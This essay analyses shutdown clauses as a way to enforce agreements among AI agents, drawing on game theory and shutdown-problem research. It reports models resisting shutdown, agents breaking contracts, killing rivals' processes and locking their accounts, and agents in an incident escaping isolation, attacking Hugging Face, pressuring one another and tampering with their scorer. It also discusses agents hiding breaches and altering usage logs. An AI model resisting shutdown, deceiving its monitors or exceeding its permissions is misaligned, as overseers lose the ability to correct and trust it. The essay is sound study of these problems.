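# Self-termination clauses: mandatory shutdown as a way to enforce agreements among AI agents

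## What a self-termination clause is and what problem it addresses

A self-termination clause is a term in an agreement between AI agents that makes shutdown the penalty for breaking the agreement. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, on behalf of a person or organisation called its operator. Agents buy services, share machines and pass work to one another, often for operators with competing interests, so an agent that relies on another's promise needs a reason to believe it. The clause is meant to provide that reason by ensuring that an agent would lose more than it gains by breaking its promise.

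In a simple example, two companies, A and B, each have an agent that submits jobs to a shared computing cluster. Each agent has promised the other to stay within a quota. If both keep the promise, both companies' jobs finish on time, which is worth 2 to each company. If only one agent exceeds its quota, its company's jobs run first and that company gets 3, while the other company's work stalls and it gets 0. If both exceed their quotas, the queue backs up and each company gets 1. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparisons between these values matter.

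| Payoffs (A, B) | B keeps the quota | B breaks the quota |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the quota | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks the quota | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. If B's agent keeps the quota, A's agent gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If B's agent breaks the quota, A's agent gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. A's agent gets 1 more by breaking the quota in both cases, and the same is true for B's agent. So both break their promises and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by keeping them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that more talk would not help, because neither side is missing any information, including what the other will gain by cheating.

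Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an experiment close to the cluster example in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Agents were asked to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Those agents had made no promises to each other, but in a separate experiment, agents playing a prisoner's dilemma over many rounds could communicate and still all defected (refused to cooperate) at the same moment. Copies of one model tend to act alike. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, so cooperation between two companies' agents might collapse less abruptly.

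Putting the promise in a contract does not ensure that an agent will keep it, either. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents built on large language models negotiated contracts and then broke them when that was convenient. The paper concludes that reliable compliance will take real institutional incentives, partly because operators may otherwise encourage their agents to defect for extra profit.

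### Commitment devices and credible threats

The general remedy is older than AI agents. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled thinking of it in graduate school and then seeing it work during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. He set it out in a 1956 essay on bargaining and in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, arguing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke knows that a show of force will not make it withdraw. The army is better off with fewer options because the enemy no longer expects it to retreat.

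This sort of arrangement is a commitment device, which limits or penalises one's own later choices so that others can believe a promise. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "hard" devices, which remove an option altogether, from "soft" ones, which leave the option open but attach a penalty. A self-termination clause is a soft device, even though the penalty is shutdown, because A's agent can still choose to exceed its quota and the clause changes only what happens afterwards.

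It also matters that both sides sign. Suppose A locked its own agent into the quota and asked nothing in return. B's agent would still earn 3 by breaking the quota and 2 by keeping it, so it would break the quota and leave A with 0. An unconditional promise by one side therefore doesn't solve the dilemma. A promise to cooperate if and only if the other side does would solve it, and so would an agreement that puts the same penalty on both.

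Let V stand for the shutdown loss, meaning what shutdown costs the party whose choice the clause is supposed to influence, in the same units as the payoffs. If shutdown follows every breach with certainty, the whole argument fits on one line:

3 − V < 2 and 1 − V < 0 whenever V > 1.

If shutdown means a loss of 2, for instance, an agent that breaks the quota alone ends with 1 instead of the 2 it would get by keeping it. Each agent now does better by keeping the quota, whatever the other does, so both keep it and neither is shut down. The loss must be larger if some breaches go undetected, and it must fall on whoever makes the decision, who may be the operator.

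All this assumes that the shutdown will happen, and announcing a penalty is not enough to make others believe that. A threat is credible when others have reason to think that someone will carry it out, and the usual test is whether that person or company would want to do so when the time comes. Suppose the clause leaves the shutdown to the breaker's own company, and A's agent has exceeded its quota, earning A its 3. Honouring the clause would leave A with 3 − V, while finding an excuse would let it keep the 3, so A will look for an excuse. B can work this out before signing, so it disregards the clause, and the two companies are back at 1 each.

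A clause can avoid this problem by giving control of the shutdown to someone who gains nothing from leniency, such as the cluster's host, or to a program that runs without anyone's approval. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or significantly costly. An automatic shutdown is nearly impossible to back out of, which is also a drawback. The paper's main example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which would have guaranteed a nuclear launch even if the leadership were incapacitated. It made retaliation believable by leaving little chance to call it off. The paper also describes an automated US missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system, but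 they trusted it.

A quota dispute has much lower stakes but involves the same tension. Some commitments are credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which also prevents humans from correcting mistakes. Hammond and colleagues also warn that an agent that can bind itself to a promise can usually bind itself to a threat, which makes extortion easier, and that in a network of linked commitments, a few that take effect can trigger others.

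### The four parts of a clause

A working self-termination clause needs an obligation, a trigger, a judge and an executor. The obligation is what each agent has promised, which in the example is to use no more of the cluster than its quota. The trigger is the condition that calls for shutdown, such as ten consecutive minutes above quota in the usage log. The judge decides whether the trigger has occurred, and may be a program, the host, a panel of agents or a person. The executor carries out the shutdown. The host of the cluster could well be both judge and executor, since it keeps the log and controls the machines.

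An agent can break its obligation without setting off the trigger, for example by running over its quota for five minutes, and a faulty meter can set off the trigger even when the agent has kept its obligation. The agent must also be able to meet the obligation. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things they can't deliver in their deployment, for example because they lack the necessary tool or memory. Such promises are defective from the start and no penalty can fix them, so a self-termination clause can only help with promises that an agent could keep but might prefer to break.

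### What "shutdown" can mean

The word covers several quite different events, and a clause that does not say which one it means has left its penalty undefined.

| Kind of shutdown | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a process | The agent's current run | Memory, credentials and model; the run can resume |
| Revoking credentials | Access to the cluster, tools and accounts | The agent, which may go on running elsewhere; new credentials restore access |
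| Deleting memory | Any use of the agent's history and notes | The model, from which the operator can start a fresh agent |
| Retiring a model | Every agent that runs on the model | The model's weights, if the developer keeps them |

The differences arise because one model can run as many agents at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for a model set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Pausing A's instance doesn't affect other instances of the same model. Retiring the model would stop all of them, including those of customers who have nothing to do with the cluster, so two companies seem unlikely to agree on it as the penalty for a quota breach.

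An agent may have handed part of its work to sub-agents, which might keep running if only the agent is stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, says that revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those the sub-agents hold. It also describes a way to make a pause permanent. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, a software environment for running agents, deleting the enclosed space that holds a frozen agent cuts off its supervising program, and the agent cannot resume.

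A retired model may still be able to run again. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company had committed to preserving model weights, the trained numbers from which a model can be run. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a broader kind of shutdown in a California bill vetoed in 2024, whose "full shutdown" covered a model's training, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. The article also describes a much narrower halt in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, where it could still run.

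### Where the idea stands

Searches of the web, research preprints and the news found no work devoted to the self-termination clause, though they were not exhaustive and such work may exist. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes even ordinary contracts between agents as "comparatively underexplored" in research on cooperation and safety. The case for the clause therefore has to draw on game theory, experiments with other penalties and devices built for other purposes.

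Commitment devices are a familiar topic in cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems and people can achieve joint gains. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation to a trusted planner, contracts and hardware. Chan and colleagues add escrow, in which a third party holds the money, and assurance contracts, under which pledges bind only if enough others pledge too. They also see promise in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out their own terms, but these need a reliable digital record of the facts. That is a serious obstacle for an agreement about the condition of a building, but a smaller one for a quota on a computing cluster, which keeps usage logs anyway. Neither list includes shutdown as a penalty. Chan and colleagues instead describe it as a loophole. If a developer has altered an agent's weights so that it must take some action, the user can escape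 the commitment by shutting the agent down. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how models behave in strategic situations, uses a binding contract with independent monitoring and substantial financial penalties as its commitment device.

The concept with the most similar name is the "contractually agreed legal kill switch" in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It is meant to let users act in real time against unlawful conduct by an AI system. That switch is a safety control that the user operates, whereas a self-termination clause is a penalty that two parties accept so that each can trust the other.

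Other proposals try to make a breach impossible. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that text alone cannot make an agent comply, and build a framework that enforces agreed constraints throughout an agent's dealings with a system. *Treaty-Following AI* applies a similar idea to states, whose agents would carry out any instruction except one that breached a designated treaty. These are hard devices in the sense used above, and where they work there is no breach to punish.

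The closest working mechanism is in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026). The paper begins with two agents that spent eleven days stuck in a loop of asking each other questions, which cost $47,000. It proposes a formal contract that lists, among other things, an agent's permitted skills, its budgets, its time limit and the conditions that end its run. A monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after each action and halts the run once any budget is exhausted, whatever the agent does. An agent can still exceed its budget, because the monitor receives the count for a model call only after the call has finished. In one trial, the monitor halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) against a limit of 40,000.

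On 70 programming problems, average use fell from 34,606 tokens without a contract to 3,461 with one. The share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant. The reduction in token use is weak evidence of deterrence, because the agents under contract could also see their remaining budget and had at most three rounds of revision, while the others had six.

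This design has all four parts of a clause: a budget, a condition triggered by exceeding it, and a monitor that serves as both judge and executor. But it doesn't involve a rival. The party that pays the bill also sets the budget and can raise it at any time. If company A put such a contract on its own agent, its rival B would gain no assurance from it, because A could lift the limit whenever breaking the quota was to its advantage.

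The halt also serves a different purpose. If it comes exactly at the quota, A's agent never gets the extra computing time and the payoff of 3 never arises. If it comes after the jobs have jumped the queue, A keeps most of what it gained and loses only the rest of a run that was about to end anyway. Ye and Tan explain that operators typically create such agents for one task and then discard them, so penalties aimed at the agent have no effect. The agents are "simply halted", and responsibility passes to the program that allocated the budget. A penalty agreed between rivals has to take away something worth more than the gain from cheating, and the rest of a disposable run may be worth almost nothing.

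## Checking that shutdown is a loss to whoever decides

The shutdown loss has to fall on whoever decides whether to keep the promise, so the first step in designing a clause is to identify what each party would lose. The agent loses the chance to achieve its goal. The operator loses the agent's service, any data that disappears with it and the time its staff spend setting up another. The model the agent runs on usually loses nothing.

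Suppose that A's agent is working on a task worth 20 to A when the cluster's host shuts it down for exceeding the quota. If nobody else can finish the task, V is 20, far more than the extra 1 A gets by breaking its promise. But A may be able to start a fresh copy of the agent that continues from the old one's notes. If the time and computing this takes are worth 0.5 to A, V is only 0.5, however valuable the task is. Breaking the quota alone then leaves A with 2.5, and keeping it leaves A with 2. B is in the same position, so both companies' agents break the quota, the host shuts both down, and each company ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the clause they would have had 1 each, so a penalty this small leaves both companies worse off than no penalty.

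A replacement may reduce the agent's own loss too, depending on its goal. If the goal is that A's jobs get done, a copy can achieve it almost as well. Only an agent whose goal is to do the jobs itself would lose the full 20.

Some evidence suggests that current models resist shutdown to protect their task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models solving maths problems learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 percent of cases. The resistance disappeared when a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. Clearer instructions also removed it, so the result doesn't prove that the models were content to be replaced.

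Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. Most responses complied. Among those that did not, 26 to 34 percent, depending on the set of tasks, put the task first or said it was nearly finished. Many others doubted that the request was genuine or gave no reason. In all three sets, non-compliance was lowest when the models were told that the team behind the task had cancelled it, which left nothing to finish. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what drives a model, but the effect of cancellation also suggests that models resist shutdown in order to finish the task. If shutdown is a loss to an agent because its task goes unfinished, then the threat of shutdown is also weaker when another agent can complete the task.

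### Replacement and new identities

An agent can already hand its work to a copy with little effort. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks, and had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the agents, PHASEONE10841, met a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It sent the newcomer a file of its findings, and the newcomer's reasoning shows that it skipped a check PHASEONE10841 had already made. If someone had shut down PHASEONE10841 at that point, much of its work would have continued.

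Stopping a process therefore achieves little if someone can restart it. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for rewriting the same software. The agents wrote scripts that repeatedly killed one another's processes. When an agent won by force, it was usually by taking away the others' access, for example by locking their accounts. The equivalent in the cluster example is to revoke A's credentials, which hurts A only if the host refuses to issue new ones.

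A fresh copy also starts with a clean record. Anthropic observes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them. Internet users could similarly escape a bad reputation by registering under a new name, a problem Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, a large population of players meets at random to play prisoner's dilemmas, and players can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Much cooperation survives, but only because newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good records, which gives players a reason to keep an established name. They proved that no other equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone) sustains significantly more cooperation.

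The host of the cluster could give every new agent a reduced share of the machines for its first week. If A loses 2 from the reduced share, it loses 2.5 in total by replacing the agent and no longer benefits from breaking the quota.

| After the shutdown | Loss to A (V) | A's payoff if it alone breaks the quota (2 if it keeps it) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can finish the task | 20 | −17 |
| A fresh copy resumes at once | 0.5 | 2.5 |
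| A fresh copy resumes after paying dues of 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The dues also fall on honest newcomers, which is the social cost that Friedman and Resnick refer to in their title. They considered entry fees, which let others trust newcomers but keep out people who would gain little from taking part. They also described how an intermediary could use standard encryption to issue each person a single free name that can't be replaced.

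One name per agent is a less clear rule than one name per person, because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties everything an AI does to a human or company behind it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into separate, lasting units with stable goals. If A decides whether to exceed the quota, thin identification may be enough, since the host can count every breach against A whichever copy committed it, though A might still return through a subsidiary. If the agent decides, the clause needs thick identification as well, because the penalty has to follow that agent through copying and renaming.

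*How to Count AIs* proposes to supply both with an "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, and that can hold property and make contracts. The AIs in control would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because they need the property to pursue those goals. An A-corp would have something to lose that outlasts any one copy. But shutting down one of the agents that run it would leave the property untouched, so the clause would have to cover the property too.

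Technical identification alone doesn't solve the problem. After one agent in the Hugging Face incident accidentally impersonated another, some of the agents began signing their messages cryptographically. METR counted at least 19 that posted public keys, and 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name, but a self-termination clause needs assurance that the same agent hasn't claimed a second name, which the signatures didn't provide.

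### The conflict between deterrence and accepting shutdown

If the agent makes the choice, the clause works only on an agent that would give something up to keep running. Many safety researchers want agents without that trait. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the goal as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. The theorems use preferences only to model an agent's behaviour, so they don't depend on whether the agent feels anything.

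The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. Leaving it alone means that the button is pressed with probability g. Trying to prevent the pressing lowers this to f, and trying to cause it raises it to h. Write U for what the agent expects if it keeps running and P for what it expects if it shuts down. The two relevant prospects are then:

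Leave: gP + (1 − g)U

Prevent: fP + (1 − f)U

Since f is smaller than g, preventing the pressing moves probability from P to U. An agent that prefers U to P will therefore choose to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers P to U will try to cause it. The theorem assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of what it prefers, and is indifferent to probability shifts between equally ranked outcomes. Its preferences must also be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available. The agent must not object to manipulating the button as such.

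The same reasoning applies to a self-termination clause. A's agent can lower its chance of shutdown by keeping the quota or by tampering with the usage log. If tampering lowers the agent's payoff by c and always works, breaking the quota and hiding it yields 3 − c, which is more than the 2 from keeping it whenever c is below 1. Increasing the agent's loss from shutdown does not change this comparison, because successful tampering avoids shutdown. The clause therefore has to raise c or make tampering less likely to work. If an agent prefers to be shut down, the clause gives it a reason to break the quota.

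The Second Theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences, meaning that it ranks any two prospects or treats them as exactly equal, would rarely be indifferent to shutdown. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of them, because adding one fact to either side of an equal pair makes it prefer that side. So an ordinary agent that is good at its job will usually care whether it is shut down, but it may prefer shutdown, in which case the clause would not deter it.

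Thornley's Third Theorem concerns agents that are minimally patient, meaning that they will sometimes accept less now for more later. He proves that if such an agent's preferences are also complete and transitive, it will in some cases accept a loss at an early step to influence whether the button is pressed at a later one, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. A self-termination clause relies on the same patience, because A's agent has to accept 2 today instead of 3 so that it can still be running tomorrow. The patience that makes the penalty effective also makes the agent willing to use resources to resist its operator.

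Thorstad doubts that these arguments show as much danger as their proponents think. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on may help some of these goals and harm others. Thorstad also separates unconditional from conditional preferences, as with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent like that would suit a self-termination clause, since it would prefer to keep running but would still stop on request. However, it may still hide the breach that would lead to a shutdown order, just as a dog that drops things on command can learn to eat them out of sight.

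### Putting the operator's loss in place of the agent's

Thornley's own solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up complete preferences by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly an agent's life from start to shutdown. For example, an agent that works to increase its user's bank balance chooses whichever of two equally long runs leaves more money in the account. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, however much the balances differ, and chooses between them at random.

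To train this, developers would give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. Thornley reports that the method worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

Together with some further conditions, POST implies that an agent maximises expected value while ignoring how its actions affect how long it runs. Thornley compares this to how a person might act if they were certain they could not change their chance of dying at any moment. Such an agent should let its operator shut it down, but a self-termination clause should also fail to deter it, as a small calculation shows.

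Suppose A's agent will run for either one day or two. Keeping the quota earns A 2 a day, and breaking it on the first day earns 3 that day. Breaking the quota earns more whether the agent runs for one day (3 rather than 2) or two (5 rather than 4), and the agent ignores that breaking it makes a one-day run more likely. Raising the value of the second day to 100 would not change the agent's choice, because it would add the same amount to both two-day totals.

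Now suppose that A must leave a deposit of 2 with the host and loses it if its agent breaks the quota. Breaking the quota then gives 1 over one day and 3 over two, while keeping the quota still gives 2 and 4. The agent therefore keeps the quota, although it has no preference about shutdown. A loss to the operator can thus replace a loss to the agent if the agent works for the operator's benefit and the loss appears when comparing runs of the same length. A deposit meets the second condition, but work lost because the agent stopped early does not, since that loss appears only in comparison with a longer run.

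This rescues the agreement, but only the deposit deters a breach. The host could keep the money and let the agent continue running, and the deterrent would be the same. Shutdown would still stop further overuse of the cluster, which may be reason enough to include it. The deposit also leaves an incentive to hide a breach. If hiding it costs 0.4 and always works, the agent can earn 2.6 for A on the first day by breaking the quota and hiding it. POST is meant to stop agents from resisting shutdown, and an agent can fully satisfy it while hiding a breach to save its operator's deposit.

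The operator's loss can also deter a breach when the agent is indifferent to shutdown. If A can set a firm limit on its agent's use of the cluster, then A decides whether to keep the promise, and it has a reason to set the limit if a shutdown would make it lose more than 1 in service and data. This is probably the most promising use of a self-termination clause, because nobody has to build an agent that strongly prefers to keep running. It does require an operator that controls its agent. If the control is imperfect, the clause gives A a reason to supervise more closely, but it cannot deter a breach that A neither chose nor knew how to prevent.

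### Agents with nothing left to lose

Even an agent that would give up a lot to keep running has little to protect once its run is nearly over. The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how this might look in practice. Many of the agents were trying to deceive the program they believed would score their work, and some of their tests required an agent willing to risk its own task. METR calls these tests "self-risking experiments". A coordinating agent assigned others as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left. Other candidates were agents that called themselves "poisoned", meaning that they had seen the answer to their task by an illegitimate route and expected the scorer to fail them for it.

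One recruit received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". It reasoned that it could not repair its own result and decided to run the experiment. Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. A third agent urged it to "honor commit", arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the information would save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but then decided to go ahead for the sake of fairness and the others. METR did not confirm that it went ahead.

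One poisoned agent agreed to continue even though it had a very large budget left. It had worried that ending its run was a bad trade, but others pressed it, and it reasoned that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." METR could not establish what happened next. Agent 49903, which had first proposed this kind of experiment, withdrew minutes before submitting its work. It estimated that the planned tampering might pose a risk of more than 20 percent to its own task and would help only in the less than 5 percent of cases that were still uncertain.

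These decisions broadly follow what each agent thought it had to lose, but the poisoned agents were wrong about that. OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answer they already had. They were prepared to give up their runs because they believed the runs were worthless. A self-termination clause therefore depends on how much an agent believes it would lose by shutting down, and other agents can persuade it that it would lose less.

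Agents may have accepted because they valued the benefit to the group. The first volunteers came forward soon after 49903 made its proposal, before the recruiters started work, and one agent called its contribution altruistic because it would never see the result. Agents may instead have yielded to pressure and instructions. KAM1196A's early reasoning included the line "We should obey collective", and several agents went ahead only after others had told them to. METR reports both kinds of reasoning and doesn't decide between them. Its staff relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts. The staff also had no access to the main model involved, so they could not test what would have happened without the recruiters.

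The two explanations would call for different changes to a clause. Suppose A's agent gains 1 by breaking the quota and loses 2 if the host shuts it down, so the penalty deters it. If the breach also gives 0.1 to each of fifty fellow agents, and the agent counts their gains as its own, the total gain is 6 and the penalty no longer deters it. The loss would then have to grow with the benefit to the group, perhaps by falling on every agent that benefited or on the operator they share. If pressure was the cause, a larger loss might not help, and the host would do better to restrict who can send instructions to an agent bound by the clause.

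The incident is only indirect evidence about deterrence, since nobody had threatened these agents with shutdown for breaking an agreement. But it suggests that the threat of cutting a run short is a weak deterrent when the run is almost over. The host of the cluster could withhold A's finished results until it has checked the last day's log, so that an agent in its final hour would still have the whole task to lose. That would not influence an agent that believes its task has already failed. For such an agent, the clause can work only if the operator also stands to lose something and is able to keep the agent within its quota.

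## Calculating whether the threat deters

Even a loss that falls on the right party deters only if it is large enough, and the host of the cluster may not notice every breach. Let p be the detection rate, the probability that the host finds a breach that has occurred. Assume for now that the host never convicts an agent that kept its promise.

A's agent gets 2 by keeping the quota. If it breaks the quota alone it gets 3, but with probability p the host shuts it down, at a loss of V. Breaking the quota is therefore worth 3 − pV on average, and the threat deters if

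3 − pV ≤ 2, which means pV ≥ 1.

The 1 on the right is the gain from defection. It is the same whatever B's agent does, so one condition is enough. For other payoffs, the rule is pV ≥ gain. If the host finds 80 percent of breaches, V must be at least 1/0.8 = 1.25, and if it finds 30 percent, V must be at least 3.33. At exactly these values, the agent does equally well whether it complies or defects, so a designer would want V somewhat higher.

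The condition comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. An offender who gains Y and pays a fine f with probability p expects

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U is the value the offender puts on an amount of money. For an offender who is indifferent to risk this comes to Y − pf, which is the calculation above with Y = 3 and f = V. The closest published relative of a self-termination clause uses the same arithmetic with certain detection. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), players in a game modelled on a stop light receive recommended moves, and one way to make them comply is a credible commitment to destroy more than 1 if they choose a different move.

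In Becker's model, an offender keeps the gain after being convicted. If the host could also cancel the extra jobs, A's agent would fall back to 2 before losing V, and the required loss would drop by 1, to 0.25 when p = 0.8 and 2.33 when p = 0.3.

A legislature can choose the size of a fine. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely, because police and courts cost money while a higher fine costs little. The designer of a self-termination clause cannot choose how much a shutdown costs a company, so it is often more useful to take V as given and work out how likely detection must be, which is p ≥ 1/V. For the losses calculated earlier, the host needs to find only 5 percent of breaches if V is 20 and 40 percent if V is 2.5. If V is 0.5, even certain detection is not enough to deter a breach.

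Whether the threat deters also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. With p = 0.8 and V = 1.25, an agent that breaks the quota ends with 1.75 or 3. With p = 0.3 and V = 3.33, it ends with −0.33 or 3. Both gambles average 2, but the second has a much wider spread, so it appeals more to an agent that likes risk and less to one that avoids it. Becker cites studies of seven kinds of felony in the United States in which the likelihood of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the severity of the punishment, which in his model means that offenders like risk. Crimes by people are weak evidence about AI agents, but a designer who doesn't know how an agent treats risk is safer with frequent detection than with a rare, large loss.

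### When one signature is enough

Suppose A can lend its machines to B's agent for a job that earns 20. B's agent can then share the proceeds, so that each company gets 10, or keep all 20, so that A gets nothing. If A doesn't lend the machines, it gets 5 from using them itself and B gets nothing. Game theorists call this a trust game. B's agent does better by keeping everything. A can foresee this, so it doesn't lend the machines, even though both companies would be better off if it lent them and B's agent shared the proceeds.

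Here a clause that binds only B's agent is enough. The agent gains 10 by keeping everything, so the clause deters it if pV ≥ 10, which requires a V of at least 12.5 when the host finds 80 percent of breaches. A then gets 10 by lending and 5 by not lending. A's signature would add nothing, because A makes no promise that it could break. B has a reason to sign alone, because signing raises its payoff from 0 to 10. A doesn't have to be sure that the clause will work, since lending is still its better choice as long as it thinks B's agent is more likely to share than not.

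AI agents can also use simulation to solve this problem. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do in the actual game. A could run a copy of B's agent on the proposed job and lend the machines only if the copy shared. The paper compares this to credible commitment, except that A decides whether to pay for B's commitment. A would simulate B's agent if doing so cost less than the benefit of being able to trust it, and B would then have less need for a penalty.

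### Why the signatures must depend on each other

In the quota example both companies can cheat, and if only one signs, the other exploits it. Suppose that pV exceeds 1 for both companies, so that an agent keeps to its quota if the clause binds it and cheats otherwise. Each company then decides whether to sign.

| Who signs | Payoffs (A, B) if each signature binds on its own | Payoffs (A, B) if signatures bind only together |
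|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Only B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each signature binds on its own, deciding whether to sign is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the original, so the clause only moves the problem to an earlier stage. If the signatures bind only if both agents sign, A loses nothing by signing when B refuses and gains 1 when B signs.

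A shutdown clause can deter one company's agent but not the other's if the other company would lose much less from a shutdown. Becker noted that a prison sentence of a given length generally costs more to an offender who could earn more outside. Suppose the loss from shutdown, V, is 20 for A, whose agent nobody can replace, and 0.5 for B, which can restart its agent at once. Even if violations are certain to be detected, A's agent keeps the quota and B's agent breaks it, so A ends up with 0 and B with 2.5. The condition pV ≥ gain must therefore hold for each party separately, and A should check B's loss as carefully as its own before signing.

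### What conditional commitments can achieve

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses a divorce to illustrate the value of a conditional promise. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer always fights. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than any other choice. If both hire flexible lawyers, they settle, and a spouse who switched to a tough lawyer would only make the other side's lawyer fight too.

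Their theorem generalises this to any game between two parties. If an outcome, or an average over several outcomes, gives each party at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent, then there are voluntary conditional commitments that produce it and that neither party would gain by departing from. In the quota example, each company can secure 1 by breaking the quota, so the cooperative outcome of 2 each qualifies. So does an arrangement in which B always keeps its quota and A tosses a coin to decide whether to break its own, which gives A an average of 2.5 and B only 1. The theorem doesn't predict which arrangement the parties will choose, and a company with a stronger bargaining position could use a conditional clause to hold the other to a poor one. Kalai and colleagues caution that their commitments are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in practice.

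The condition under which a clause takes effect needs careful wording. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Two players who each promise to match the other's move have the opposite problem, since both cooperating and both defecting would satisfy their promises. The paper avoids both problems by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment, not on the resulting action. So A's clause should take effect if B has signed the same clause. If each clause took effect only when the other party's agent kept its quota, both agents could break their quotas without triggering either clause.

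*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) had already shown how to make a conditional promise in software. In its example, which resembles the cluster, two programmers must decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other as a file. Both submit the same program, which compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. With the payoffs used here, both get 2. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium and extended the result to games with any number of players.

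The penalty for deviating is the other program's refusal to cooperate, so nobody has to shut anything down. But comparing texts is fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions defect on each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, looked for a program without this weakness. Another solution is a program that cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, made this theory checkable by computer and extended it to programs with only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma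 experiments, more transparency increased how much cooperation could be stable. They treat this as a risk, because agents that are supposed to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

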